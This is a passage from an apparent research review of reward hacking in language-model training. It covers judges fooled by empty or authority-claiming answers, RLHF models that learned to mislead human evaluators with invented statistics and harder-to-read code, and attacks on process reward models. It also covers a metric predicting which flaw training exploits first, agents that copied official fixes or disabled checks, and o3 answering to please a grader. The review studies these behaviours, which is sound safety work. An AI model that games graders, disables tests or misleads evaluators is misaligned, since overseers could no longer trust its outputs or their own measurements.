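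A policy that is usually right can gain less from having wrong answers accepted, because the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason at length, it began at about 84 percent accuracy, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. The judge's errors also depended on its instructions. It accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers when asked to recompute the answer while looking at the policy's solution, but 1.2 percent when it had to commit to its own answer first. It could evidently solve most of these problems, but accepted the policy's wrong solutions anyway. Making the judge answer first helps less on problems it can't solve or that have no single answer.

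### Misleading people

A careful person could still have caught every error in the mathematics experiments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people catch a model's errors in practice. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against one of two reward models. The first was trained on people's assessments of such arguments, and the second on votes from a public website where users compare chatbots.

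In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned reward if they passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The reward was a fixed rule rather than a learned evaluator, but the researchers chose it to imitate people, who had mostly checked programs with a few easy tests of their own.

Paid evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had 3 minutes per question or 10 minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments. Correctness had barely changed, but approval had risen. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training:

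| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators checked the trained model's work just as carefully, using the full 3 minutes on the questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people much less often.

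Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one choice and ended up defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong choice and backed it with invented statistics or selective quotations. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one case, its program passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the original model's program, but it passed every test that the evaluator wrote, while the original program often failed the first.

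These policies learned to satisfy a reward model or a simple rule. What they learned also misled people they had never trained against, probably because the reward model and the rule were both built to reproduce human judgments. The evaluators would presumably have done better with more time, and the study did not test experts with unlimited time.

The mistakes here were harder for people to see than the ones in the Go attacks. A player with a few months' experience might have seen how to save KataGo's ring, and the end of the game revealed the mistake anyway. These evaluators could not see the mistake in the time they had, and there was no final score to correct them later. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check a few outputs can make the same errors. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching a model that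 other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own programming model.

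## How large are the regions where learned evaluators err?

The policies in these experiments reached their evaluators' errors, but that doesn't show how common such errors are. An evaluator might fail on a huge range of outputs, or only on a few that happen to be easy to find. The size of an exploit region can mean any of the following:

- the share of all possible outputs that are exploits, counting every string of text equally
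- the probability that the policy writes an exploit
- the effort it takes to find one, such as the number of outputs a search must score first

These can disagree completely. Suppose three invented evaluators grade answers of exactly ten lowercase letters. There are 26^10 such answers, or about 141 trillion. Each evaluator makes one kind of mistake:

| What the evaluator wrongly accepts | Share of all strings | Policy's chance of writing it | Scored answers needed to find it |
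|---|---|---|---|
| The word "definitely" | 1 in 141 trillion | 2% | About 50 from the policy |
| Any string without vowels | 12% | 1 in a billion | About 8 random strings, or a billion from the policy |
| One meaningless string, with partial credit for each correct letter | 1 in 141 trillion | Practically zero | At most about 250, changing one letter at a time |

A policy writes "definitely" almost at once, although a region containing only that word is as small as a region can be. It would hardly ever write a ten-letter string without vowels, although there are 17 trillion of them. A search can find the meaningless string only because the score rises with each correct letter. Without partial credit, the search would need about 70 trillion guesses on average.

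Early in ordinary training, the probability that the policy writes an output in an error region matters most, because training can only reinforce what the policy writes. For a deliberate attack, the effort needed to find such an output matters more, and it depends on the kind of search. The region's share of all possible outputs is the least informative about training, though it is perhaps what "blind spot" first brings to mind.

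### Gibberish that scores well

Almost all possible text is gibberish, so scoring random strings estimates the share of possible text that fools a reward model. When Zhang and colleagues trained policies to fool reward models with gibberish, they also scored 800 strings of 2,048 random tokens. None scored higher than GPT-5's answers on the top-ranked reward model, so the share is probably below half a percent. On a second reward model, built on Qwen, 1 percent of the random strings scored higher than GPT-5's answers, compared with 93 to 98 percent of the trained policies' outputs.

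Even 1 percent of all strings that long is an enormous number, but a policy that writes sensible text will almost never produce one of them. The trained attackers found such strings using only the scores, so a search can find a region even when it makes up a tiny share of all text.

Whether a search finds a reward model's errors also depends on the kind of text it tries. In one version of the attack, the full outputs averaged above 30 points, far more than GPT-5's answers. Cutting off the last 256 tokens reduced the average to about 7, far less than GPT-5's. If the search had been limited to shorter text, the reward model might have looked sound. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports that models can also look misleadingly robust in smaller searches. Its attack edited rejected answers until a reward model scored them above the preferred ones, trying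 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps.

### Process reward models under increasing pressure

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested three such models for mathematics. They made small changes to existing solutions, then searched directly for text that raises the score, and finally trained policies on the scores. Two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance that a solution will succeed. The third, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, looks for the first mistake, so a solution gets the score of its worst step.

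Rewording a solution, or making it longer or shorter, usually changed the two larger models' scores by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were less consistent about real errors. When the researchers inserted a false assumption into a solution, the Qwen model's average score fell by 0.78 but the Skywork model's by only 0.15. The paper's text contradicts its averages on which model was better at detecting when a solution answered an entirely different problem.

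Removing the problem altogether lowered average scores by only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had already reported a similar result in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. When they used the smaller Skywork model to choose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy was 66.5 percent with the problem included and 66.1 percent without it. They conclude that such models mainly check whether a solution is coherent. But a solution often repeats much of the problem, so the model may be able to infer the problem from the solution.

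Next, Tiwari and colleagues ran a *gradient search*, which uses a model's weights to work out which changes would raise its score. The search chose up to 100 tokens to add to eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest. The researchers then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions from the 2025 contest:

| Process reward model | 2024 solutions, before | 2024, after search | 2025 solutions, before | 2025, same tokens added |
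|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion (best result, 50 tokens) | 0.287 | 0.352 | 0.320 | 0.389 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The small Skywork model failed almost completely, the larger one failed slightly, and the Qwen model resisted. These averages are rough because each group had only eight solutions. The Qwen model's starting score was more than twice as high in one group as in the other.

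Tiwari and colleagues also estimated the size of the high-scoring region, or *basin*, around the text they had found. They changed the tokens slightly and computed the volume under the resulting surface of scores. For the small Skywork model and 100 tokens, this volume was 2.2 times as large as around random tokens, so the high score survived small changes. But a taller peak also has more volume under it, so the ratio doesn't measure width alone. A high ratio also doesn't show that an attack worked. The ratio was 3.7 for the Qwen model, even though the search had failed to raise that model's score.

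Finally, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 problems, once against the small Skywork model and once against the Qwen model. They report rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4 percent, but the runs differed. Against Skywork, reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent. Against Qwen, which had resisted the gradient search, reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. This earned full reward because the Qwen model only checks for mistakes, and the sentence makes no claims that could be wrong.

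The successful exploit replaced the solution with an ordinary sentence that a chat model might well write anyway. The gradient search only added text to flawed solutions, so it could not have found this exploit, and its failure showed that one kind of search was hard.

The Skywork run also casts doubt on the earlier finding about style. On new problems, the trained policy's solutions scored 0.641 on average, compared with 0.246 for the starting policy. Rewording them without changing the mathematics reduced the average to 0.472, so 43 percent of the gain depended on wording. These scores came from the small Skywork model, while the style test used the larger one, and this may explain part of the difference. The style test also used ordinary solutions, whereas training had selected for wording that the reward model scored highly.

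### Answers with no content

AI judges can fail on even less. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, began with a training run that had collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly phrases that introduce a solution without giving one, and the judge was marking them correct even though it had the reference answer. The researchers then tested ten such answers, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and introductory phrases in several languages. They used five sets of questions, mostly in mathematics:

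| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest for any one answer and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, a specialized verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Larger judges were not reliably safer, at least among these models, which are now old. Among Qwen2.5 models, the acceptance rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, where the judge was barely better than chance at ordinary grading. It rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Having the judge reason first and take a majority vote reduced the 72-billion-parameter model's average acceptance rate to 50.9 percent but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's to 40.4 percent.

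Hiding the question from the judge helped much more on mathematics than on general reasoning. On grade-school math problems, the larger Qwen judge went from accepting 87.6 percent of the empty answers to accepting none, possibly because a judge that sees the question starts solving it and then credits the answer with its own solution. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question, acceptance fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent.

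Ten strings are a tiny fraction of all text, but each made the weakest judges err on many questions. Policies rarely write such strings unprompted. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) sampled 174,760 answers from a small Qwen model, and only 19 matched any of 14 known patterns of this kind.

### More accurate and easier to exploit

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that fine-tuning made one verifier easier to exploit even though it became more accurate. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to check mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The share of correct answers it recognized rose from 49 to 62 percent, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68 to 73 percent.

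They then trained 7-billion-parameter policies with each version as a backup to the rule-based checker. The policy's average benchmark score peaked at 57.3 with the original model but only 55.6 with the more accurate version, compared with 55.0 for the rules alone. After about 450 training iterations with the more accurate version, the reward surged while GPT-4o's grades for the same answers did not, and later the grades fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol or long stretches of gibberish.

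Huang and colleagues tested many verifiers on 13 patterns of this kind, using 471 problems. Fine-tuning raised their verifier's acceptance of answers that merely claim to be authoritative from 21.7 to 35.0 percent, and of empty symbols from 23.6 to 29.5 percent. It lowered acceptance of gibberish from 20.8 to 10.6 percent, but the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier still exploited it with gibberish. The policy trained with the original model never exploited symbols or gibberish, even though that model accepted each more than 20 percent of the time.

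Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to exploit the original model. Averages may also hide the strings that matter, since Lyu and colleagues found that one string's acceptance rate can differ from its pattern's average by up to 67 points. Either way, accuracy on ordinary answers again poorly predicted what a policy could exploit.

### Smaller regions or patched flaws?

Some verifiers accept almost none of the known patterns. The clearest case is xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. In Huang and colleagues' main results, its 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1 percent of the answers for any pattern. When they trained a policy with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. Some recent general-purpose models also do well. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, Qwen3.6-35B accepted essentially one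 of the 14 strings.

To build a more resistant verifier, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, all labelled wrong, to 160,000 examples of graded answers. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model, Master-RM, accepted the ten empty test answers only 0.1 percent of the time and agreed with human graders about as well as before. None of the ten appeared among the added sentences, so the model had generalized beyond its training examples. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training in grading. The base model accepted 12.6 percent of the empty answers before any such training and 1.1 percent after training on the original 160,000 examples alone.

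A low acceptance rate may still reflect the choice of test strings more than the judge's robustness. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2 percent of Huang and colleagues' patterns, which on its own would suggest that the judge was nearly immune, but it accepted 66.8 percent of Zhao and colleagues' empty answers. The prompts and problems also differed, so the strings may not explain the whole gap.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested more directly whether judges that reject known strings also reject new ones. They used general-purpose judge models to generate short strings, up to seven tokens long, that the models themselves considered likely text. They then tried the strings that worked on specialized judges. Each range covers four sets of questions:

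| Judge | Fooled by any of ten known strings | Fooled by any newly found string |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 0–0.3% | 49–99.8% |
| Master-RM | 0–0.02% | 2–10% |
| General-Verifier | 0–0.02% | 0–4% |

The new sets often contained hundreds of strings, and a judge counted as fooled on a question if any one of them worked, so some of the increase comes from more attempts. Even so, the results showed that Omni-Judge had only seemed safe, while Master-RM mostly held up. Omni-Judge's flaw was narrow, since it came largely from fragments of chat formatting that software could strip out before grading. Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose judge, had a broader weakness. Ordinary words fooled it too, so filtering out formatting and other suspicious strings reduced its failure rate only from 98.3 to 94.5 percent.

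The known strings were the same ten that Zhao and colleagues had used, yet in their tests Omni-Judge accepted them 14.3 percent of the time on average and General-Verifier 9.7 percent. The rates most likely differ because the prompts did, so an acceptance rate applies to a judge with a particular prompt. General-Verifier's low rates here were also misleading, because when Li and colleagues used it to train a small policy, all five runs collapsed. The policy wrote unfinished solutions with no answer, and the verifier made up an answer and approved it.

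Li and colleagues also fine-tuned judges on the strings they had found. Training on a simple sample cut Omni-Judge's failure rate on that kind of string from 99 percent to zero, but it did not help on strings found with other model families, where the rate went from 30 to 32 percent. Training on a sample balanced across nine types of string reduced that second rate to 10 percent, and the judge's failure rate was 12 percent on nearly 4,000 strings from a later search.

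Fine-tuning Qwen3-30B on even the simple sample reduced its failures on unfamiliar strings from 98 percent to 0.4 percent. In training on competition mathematics, 5 of 10 policies collapsed into exploiting the original judge, while none of the 10 trained against the fine-tuned judge exploited it to that extent. The policies exploited the original judge mostly by submitting empty answers. Across this experiment and a similar one on grade-school problems, accepted empty answers fell from 11,594 to 74. The fine-tuning had targeted other strings, so the exploit region did shrink in this case.

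A renewed search for strings that fool the fine-tuned Qwen judge tried 807 candidates and found none that worked. This result is encouraging, but the search covered only short strings from one method that needs little compute, whereas finding new attacks on patched versions of KataGo took hundreds of GPU-days or more.

The answers on all these lists also have little or no content, and policies rarely write such answers before training rewards them. Plausible wrong answers are far more common, and the weaker judges that Zhou and Mahmoud and colleagues studied often gave them credit even before training. Ordinary mistakes therefore make up most of the exploit region when answers are weighted by how often a policy writes them. A judge can reject every known trick and still accept these mistakes.

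## Which flaws does training find, and how soon?

How soon training finds a flaw depends partly on how often the policy triggers it and how often the evaluator then accepts the result. Lyu and colleagues combined these two rates into one number and tested whether it predicts which flaw a policy will exploit first.

### Exposure

A policy's *propensity* for a kind of output is how often it writes such outputs before training starts. The evaluator's *false-positive rate* is how often it accepts them although they are wrong. The product of the two is the flaw's *exposure*:

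exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

Multiplying this by the number of answers per training step gives the number of exploits that the evaluator can be expected to reward in each early step. Lyu and colleagues sampled 256 answers per step. If 4 percent of them consist only of the words "Thought process:", and the judge accepts that answer 61 percent of the time, the policy earns

256 × 0.04 × 0.61 ≈ 6.2 rewards per step

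Suppose the judge accepts another empty answer 90 percent of the time, but the policy writes it in only 0.5 percent of cases. The policy would then earn about 1.2 rewards per step from that answer. Although this is the judge's worse error, the policy will probably exploit "Thought process:" first. The exposures below are all given in rewards per step.

### Planting the flaws

The policy was the small Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters). Its unprompted answers had matched the 14 known patterns only 19 times in 174,760. At that rate, even a judge that accepted every matching answer would give about 0.03 rewards per step. In a preliminary check, Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted any answer without a boxed result, and the policy began to exploit it after about 300 such rewards. Collecting 300 rewards at the lower rate of 0.03 per step would take over 10,000 steps, or nearly 3 million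 answers, whereas their runs lasted 300 steps.

The researchers therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 examples. Most were the policy's own correct answers, and the rest showed the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples. The researchers made three starting policies this way, rotating the percentages so that each pattern appeared once at each level. A given judge's false-positive rate on a pattern then stayed the same across the three policies, while the pattern's propensity changed.

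Seven judges, with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, compared the policy's answers with reference answers to mathematics problems. Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often each judge accepted each pattern on 471 problems. They also split the training problems into a hard set, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and an easy set, which it had solved five to seven times.

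Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, both sets of problems and all three starting policies. Nine more tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three used policies without any planted patterns. A flaw counted as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted answers of its kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row.

### Which flaw came first

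The policy exploited at least one flaw in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first was the one with the highest exposure:

| Predictor | Runs in which it named the first flaw |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 |

In five of these runs, the first flaw had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. The false-positive rate predicted whether a policy would exploit a flaw at all nearly as well as exposure did. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, an exploited flaw had a higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97.4 percent of comparisons, and a higher false-positive rate in 93.7 percent. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance, at 37.9 percent. Exposure also fits the results for Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier, which was more accurate than its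 base model but easier to exploit. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the base model in only one.

Doubling a flaw's exposure roughly halved the time to exploitation. The formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the 12 runs gives about 43 steps for a flaw with an exposure of 6.2 and about 140 for one with an exposure of 2. The policy had earned between 234 and 804 rewards from a flaw by the time the flaw counted as exploited. No flaw with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited.

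The researchers then recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six of these, they planted only two patterns, in 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples, and chose pairs in which one pattern had the higher propensity and the other the higher false-positive rate. In one pair, some answers cited "advanced algorithms" as their authority, and others claimed to be provable without giving a proof. The judge accepted the first kind 61 percent of the time and the second 90 percent, but the policy wrote the first kind at least three times as often. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first in all six runs, although exploitation began sooner than the formula's central estimate.

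In the other four runs, a rule rejected one pattern outright, as a developer's patch would. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw came first in three of them. When the rule blocked the original first flaw, another took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than that flaw had.

### Why only hard problems

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, and the GRPO formula explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share q of a group's answers, the mean score is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). The advantage of an accepted answer is therefore

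(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q)

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21 percent of answers to hard problems and 64 percent of answers to easy ones. At those rates, an accepted exploit gets an advantage of about 1.9 on a hard problem and 0.75 on an easy one, so each reward on a hard problem counts about 2.6 times as much.

The judge also rejects some exploits, and these get a negative advantage. If it accepts a flaw with probability f, the average advantage of writing that exploit is

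(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For a flaw accepted 61 percent of the time, this comes to about +0.98 on hard problems and −0.06 on easy ones. On easy problems, the exploit does slightly worse than the policy's usual answers, so training discourages it slightly, no matter how often the policy writes it.

The same comparison explains why a second flaw sometimes replaced the first. Once most of a group has a flaw that the judge accepts 61 percent of the time, the group's average approaches 61 percent and that flaw gains little more. A flaw accepted 90 percent of the time still scores above that average. In one of the two-pattern runs, the false claims of authority took hold at step 50. The unsupported claims of proof took hold at step 70 and had replaced them by step 300, although their exposure before training was only 0.89. In all six runs where a second flaw took hold, the judge accepted it more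 often than the first. But the second flaw can take over only if the policy is still writing it when the first stops gaining. In another run with the same pair, the policy had stopped writing the second flaw, and the first remained.

### How rare is rare enough?

These experiments used one small policy, runs of 300 steps and patterns that other researchers had already catalogued. In the main runs, the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than would normally get into training data. The results are good evidence about which of several available flaws a policy finds first, but weaker evidence about how often policies find flaws unaided. Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy learned to answer with single symbols and gibberish although nobody had planted those patterns, so the rate of 0.03 rewards per step does not hold for every policy.

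The exposure below which flaws stayed unexploited isn't universal either. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which the AI company secretly rewarded a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for using a particular word. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest, with 128 answers per step:

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
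|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

"Tuesday" began with an exposure of about 0.2 but was close to taking over by step 100. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the policy, was 100 times the one Lyu and colleagues used. A story can also include an extra word and still be good, while an answer of "Thought process:" cannot be correct. The starting rates for the rarest words are probably rough, since one occurrence in 640 stories would give 0.16 percent. Still, Prime Intellect found no frequency low enough for the model to ignore the reward, and concluded that rare exploits are slow to emerge but not safe.

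Its experiments also complicate the finding about difficulty. The company gave the model a list of writing requirements and secretly rewarded the word "silver". The word spread fastest when the requirements were practically impossible, reaching half of the answers in 38 steps. But it also spread quickly when they were trivially easy, taking 47 to 51 steps, compared with 58 to 77 when the model could gradually improve at meeting them. The secret reward was added to the normal score, so when every answer met the requirements, only the word could raise the total. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, an exploit could earn no more than a correct answer, and correct answers were common on easy problems.

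An exposure audit also needs a list of flaws to measure. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to estimate the probability of coding exploits that were still too rare to measure easily. It started a model's reasoning with text about cheating, recorded how often an exploit followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to begin that way on its own. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated an exploit rate of about 3 in a billion, but the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce a cheating program. At one early checkpoint, 35 of the 56 observed exploits followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The experiment used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so early exploits might look different in a real run.

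### Other influences on timing

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied when policies start exploiting rubric judges. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer contains a chosen shortcut, such as self-praise. Because the researchers know the score without the bonus, they can tell when the policy starts pursuing the shortcut at the expense of the task.

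They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with one shortcut at a time. During the first 60 steps, they also measured whether good answers contained the shortcut more often than bad ones did. They expressed this as an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the shortcut was more common in good answers and below 1 if it was more common in bad ones:

| Task | Shortcut | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
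|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | Kind or reassuring closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health advice | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | Kind or reassuring closing | – | Never |
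| Health advice | Fixed structure | – | Never |

The researchers' explanation is that training on the real task also makes a shortcut more common if good answers already contain it, and less common if it appears mostly in bad answers. They suspect that the last two shortcuts were too rare for the policy to find in time. The pattern is plausible but rests on one run per row, and the odds ratio doesn't account for how common each shortcut was initially. Some shortcuts were also harder to produce. When told to use the fixed structure, the model did so only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the others. That shortcut also spread more slowly than the rest after exploitation began.

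Other researchers have studied timing in programming tasks, where the reward comes from tests rather than a learned evaluator. Policies find flaws in tests by the same kind of sampling. Lyu and colleagues report that in *CATCH* (2026), a coding environment with built-in loopholes, a model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward both affect when hacking emerges.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that a policy's propensity to hack before training is alone a poor guide to how soon hacking becomes common. They recorded 325 runs with Qwen models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and noted when hacks first made up at least half of the sampled programs. Some policies that hacked more often before training took much longer to reach that point than policies that had rarely hacked. The same starting policy also reached it at very different times when they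 changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of attempts per problem. These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who compared flaws competing within one run, because exposure can rank those flaws even if the run's settings determine how fast all of them spread.

In one of the two environments, the policy could see a few example tests. At first, incorrect programs that happened to pass these tests were fairly common, and programs that hardcoded the expected outputs were much rarer. Hardcoding eventually dominated, probably because it works on almost any problem, so rewarding it on one problem encourages it on others. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks this kind of spread between problems and fitted it to their smaller runs. They used it to choose four orderings of the training problems, which delayed hacking by an average of 96.6 percent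 compared with four standard orderings.

### Rewarded errors that do not spread

A policy can keep earning reward from an evaluator's errors without exploiting them more than it did at the start. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this on a public set of programming tasks whose original tests, about three per task, accept some wrong programs. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the original tests and another with about a hundred extra tests per task, keeping everything else the same. Zhang preregistered the main analyses.

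Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. This is close to a direct measure of exposure, since it counts wrong programs that the policy writes and the tests accept. It predicted well where the policy would later earn undeserved reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across tasks. On the tasks it flagged, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the rest.

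But the overall share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests barely changed, from 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training to 15.2 percent in the last. It did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, although only one of those experiments was large enough to rule out a modest rise. On new tasks, the model trained with the extra tests did only 0.2 points better than the model trained without them. The extra tests were sometimes wrong, and Zhang confirmed that about half of the rewarded programs that failed them were really incorrect.

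The original tests gave a correct program and a lucky wrong one the same reward, so the reward didn't favour the wrong one when both appeared in a group. The wrong programs also had little in common that the policy could reuse. On the task with the most confirmed cases, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already made most of the same kinds of error. Lyu and colleagues' patterns, by contrast, can work on any problem. High exposure therefore shows where a policy will get undeserved reward, but not whether it will learn to seek more of it.

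### Sampling compared with the search in Go

One of Lyu and colleagues' runs produced 76,800 answers, not far below the 92,000 games behind the pass attack on KataGo. The two systems differed more in what they could learn from each attempt. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails, whereas the Go adversary learned even from games it lost, because its network was also trained to predict other things, such as which player would end up owning each point on the board.

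The adversary's search gave it a second advantage, because training pushed its network toward the moves the search selected. An effective move could therefore become common even if the network had initially given it a low probability. Ordinary language-model training can reinforce an exploit only after the model happens to write all of it.

This matters most for exploits that take several choices. Suppose an exploit requires five unusual choices in a row, and the policy makes each one 10 percent of the time. It will complete the exploit about once in 100,000 answers, or once every 390 training steps at 256 answers per step. If each choice earned its own reward, the policy would find each one after about 10 attempts. The Go curriculum did something similar by starting the adversary against versions of KataGo it could already sometimes beat. Without such help, ordinary training can still find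 a single symbol that fools a judge, but a short run would probably not find an exploit as elaborate as the cyclic attack.

### What would make ordinary training search better

Longer runs give a policy more chances to write a rare exploit, if the exploit works on more than one prompt. They also give the policy time to adopt an exploit it has found, which can require little KL divergence even if the exploit was very rare. Larger batches produce more answers per step, but each update averages over the batch, so 300 rewards might no longer be enough for the policy to learn to exploit a flaw.

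Sampling more answers per prompt is a simple form of exploration. If a policy writes an exploit once in 1,000 answers, a group of 16 answers will contain at least one exploit about 1.6 percent of the time, and a group of 64 will contain one about 6.2 percent of the time. If the exploit is the only accepted answer in its group, its advantage is also larger, at 7.9 in a group of 64 compared with 3.9 in a group of 16. Deng and colleagues found that hacking could become dominant sooner with more attempts per problem.

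When training data contains examples of cheating, a model may need almost no search to find a flaw. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models solve arithmetic puzzles by editing one file that states the puzzle and another that checks the solution. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on all the solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the check, about 15,600 in total, of which about 1.2 percent had passed by cheating. Several of these models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, typically within 100 steps, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ended up cheating on 96 percent of puzzles. A Llama model of similar size still hardly ever cheated.

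Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples in a fixed set of 2,000. Three smaller models began to cheat sooner when the share was 10 or 20 percent than when it was 5 percent. The examples also affected how models cheated. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model disabled the check, as some of o4-mini's solutions had, while a smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat without examples changed the puzzle's target number.

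Stronger starting policies may find exploits without being shown examples. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that agents training on software projects searched a project's version history for the official fix, or copied finished code from elsewhere in the environment. Nobody had planted these exploits, and the researchers had to remove the history and the finished code. In one case, the model found the fix, applied it and checked that it worked. An agent that can test an exploit before submitting it has some of the advantage that search gave the Go adversary, though this agent was getting around a programming task rather than fooling a learned evaluator.

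A policy that can exploit a flaw may still rarely try to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 programming problems with planted loopholes and hints about how to find them. The models learned to use the loopholes very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for loopholes.

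## Do policies learn to please the grader as such?

The cyclic adversary learned to exploit one weakness in one Go program, which rarely helped it against other opponents. A language model could learn something more general, because its training text describes graders, tests and reinforcement learning. It can infer that something is probably scoring its answer and then write what it predicts will score well.

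*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from late in a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The prompt asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

A *reward-seeking* model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a set of tests or a monitor. Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A policy can learn a habit of skipping difficult tests without representing a grader at all. A reward-seeker can also behave well for as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour, and during that time its answers look the same as those of a model that simply does what its developers want.

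### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To tell the two apart, the researchers changed models' beliefs about the grader and checked whether the models' behaviour also changed. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because capable models often suspect a test. One model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it thought graders would reward that choice.

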